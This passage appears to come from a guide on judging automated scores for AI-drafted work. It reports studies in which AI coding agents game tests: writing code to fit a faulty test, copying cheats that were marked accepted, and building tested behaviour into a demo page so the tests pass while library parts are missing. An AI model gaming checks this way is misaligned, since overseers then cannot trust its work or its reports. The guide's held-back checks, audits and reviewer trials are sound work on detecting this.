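When agents share their work, one agent's accepted cheat can lead others to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the faulty test.

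Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence explaining that code would be labeled accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated. Telling an AI what score it needs for approval could plausibly have a similar effect.

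Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

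The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and honest work could never pass. An honest draft of the financial brief can pass all ten checks, so its author has less reason to cheat. But if drafting agents can read earlier approved briefs, one trick that got past the figures check could spread to many drafts, which would raise the check's false-accept rate even though the check hadn't changed.

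### Checks that the AI cannot see

A held-back check is one whose content and results the drafting AI never sees. It can catch work that only appears to meet the visible checks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a code checker on 100 wrong programs. The checker accepted 26 of them before the researchers added hidden tests, and none afterward.

For the brief, a tool could hold back a third strong check, which compares the text with a different part of the filing. Suppose that, because of revision, a draft that passes the other ten checks has only an 84% probability of being sound. If the held-back check still passes 95% of sound drafts and 40% of faulty ones, passing it too raises the probability to about 92%, assuming its errors are independent of the other checks' errors.

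A check is no longer held back once the AI can act on its results, even if the test code stays secret. In one version of the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the model received only a pass or fail result for each fix. Eight of the 14 fixes that it revised to pass the check still failed the benchmark's tests.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to build a reusable software library for displaying data tables. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests. They saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but not its code.

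In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent used the tests and finished with 221 or 222 passes. Agents without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189. But in seven of the 11 runs, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had built the tested behavior into a demonstration page instead. When the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code in one such run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The tests accurately checked what the page did, but not whether the library was responsible for it.

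A tool should therefore run held-back checks once, after the last revision, and send the results to the reviewer. If the draft fails a check and goes back to the AI with the reason, that check is no longer held back for that draft.

### Auditing the score

A team can learn what a score means in practice by carefully reviewing a random sample of drafts at every score level. The top level matters most when top-scoring drafts are approved automatically, because nobody reads them outside the audit. The auditors shouldn't see the scores, since they could influence the auditors' judgment.

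Suppose a team audits 100 drafts of the brief at each of four levels, and the results match the rates in the worked example:

| Score | Share of all drafts | Found sound, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 90 | 30% | 73 | 64% to 81% |
| 80 | 16% | 32 | 24% to 42% |
| 70 | 7% | 10 | 6% to 17% |

This score ranks drafts well but isn't calibrated, since only about a third of the drafts that score 80 are sound. The team could keep using the score to sort drafts, and show reviewers the share of drafts with a similar score that audits found sound. It should audit revised drafts separately, because a perfect score may mean that 95% of first attempts are sound but only 84% of revised drafts are. The team also needs to run new audits when the drafting model or the checks change.

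If an audit finds no faults at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate. With a fault rate of q, the chance that n random drafts are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3 ÷ n. After n clean audits, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3 ÷ n:

| Clean audits | Upper limit on the fault rate |
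|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding no faults in 30 audited drafts is only weak evidence that the fault rate is low. In the worked example, 4.7% of drafts with perfect scores are faulty, yet a sample of 30 would have a 24% chance of containing no faulty drafts. If the team finds one fault, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of drafts audited.

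*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, cautions that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked. If auditors catch only 80% of faults, 300 audits that find none give an upper limit on the fault rate of 1.25% instead of 1%.

Lijo uses the rule to estimate how much evidence a team needs before it stops checking. In the example with a threshold of 0.85%, the team needs 352 audits without a fault. A team that already reviews every draft can collect this evidence before it turns on automatic approval, if the reviews are careful.

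### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades also combine many checks into one public mark. In the United States, a 1976 federal model code scored restaurants out of 100, with 44 possible violations worth one to five points each. The 1940 version gave restaurants less room to offset a failure on one check with passes on others, since they had to meet all 17 requirements to get an A.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analyzed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grades did little to help customers choose. New York's grades varied more, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its later cleanliness. Ho suggests that New York's complicated criteria made it hard for inspectors to score consistently.

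Ho found no clear reduction in foodborne illness after New York introduced restaurant grades in 2010. The system also shifted inspectors' time from the most hazardous restaurants to settling the grades of less risky ones. Newspapers had noticed a suspicious number of restaurants near the cutoff between A and B. A team could look for a similar clustering of scores just above its own approval threshold.

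The best-known evidence for restaurant hygiene grades is a 2003 Los Angeles study that credited them with a 20% fall in hospitalizations for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) improved the data and methods in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that this result did not hold up.

Restaurants also appear to have responded to the grades. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* reports that inspection scores improved in New York and concludes that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules. Compliance may well have improved, but the grades reward higher inspection scores, so those scores can't show by themselves that food became safer. Audits of AI-generated work have the same problem if they only repeat the original checks. An auditor of the brief should compare it with the filing and look for any fault, including those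 that no check covers.

### Testing the reviewers

A well-calibrated score can still make reviewers worse at their job. To test for this, a team can give the same drafts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with the score and one without, and compare the share of faults each group catches, the share of sound drafts each rejects, and the time each takes. If the group with the score works faster but catches fewer faults, the team can weigh the time saved against the harm from the additional missed faults.

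To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, such a trial needs about 290 independent judgments of faulty drafts in each group. Several judgments of the same draft don't count as independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared two AI review methods that found planted defects in 22 and 14 of 24 attempts. The difference looked statistically significant (p = 0.017) until the analysis accounted for the attempts coming from only eight cases (p = 0.0625).

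Planted errors make such trials practical, because the team knows where the errors are and doesn't have to wait for them to occur. But the result can depend on which errors the team plants. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught every textbook programming error in every run, but its detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% for errors that required knowledge of a particular field.

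Planted errors can also make the score look more reliable than it is. If a team plants only wrong figures that the figures check catches, the score will fall whenever a draft is faulty, and reviewers who trust it will do well. The trial also needs faulty drafts with high scores, such as one that omits a lawsuit but passes all ten checks, because reviewers are most likely to over-rely on the score with those drafts.

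Planting errors makes faults more common, which can change how people search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people look for targets in images. Making the targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. A trial in which half the drafts are faulty may therefore overstate the share of faults that reviewers catch in ordinary work. The effect could be smaller for people reviewing the brief, because they seldom learn right away whether they were right. Some of the studies found the effect only when participants got that feedback after each image.

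Some organizations plant errors in everyday work to keep people alert, much as airport scanners sometimes add images of fictitious weapons to real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with students searching for a letter T among similar shapes. Adding images that all contained a T raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25% and helped the students find more of the targets in the original set. In a later experiment with two targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the added images. Similarly, reviewers who keep encountering planted wrong figures might get better at finding wrong figures but not at noticing an omitted lawsuit.

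Teams can reduce these problems by keeping planted errors rare, varying them, and basing some on faults that earlier reviewers missed. They also need to record every planted error and remove it before releasing the draft.
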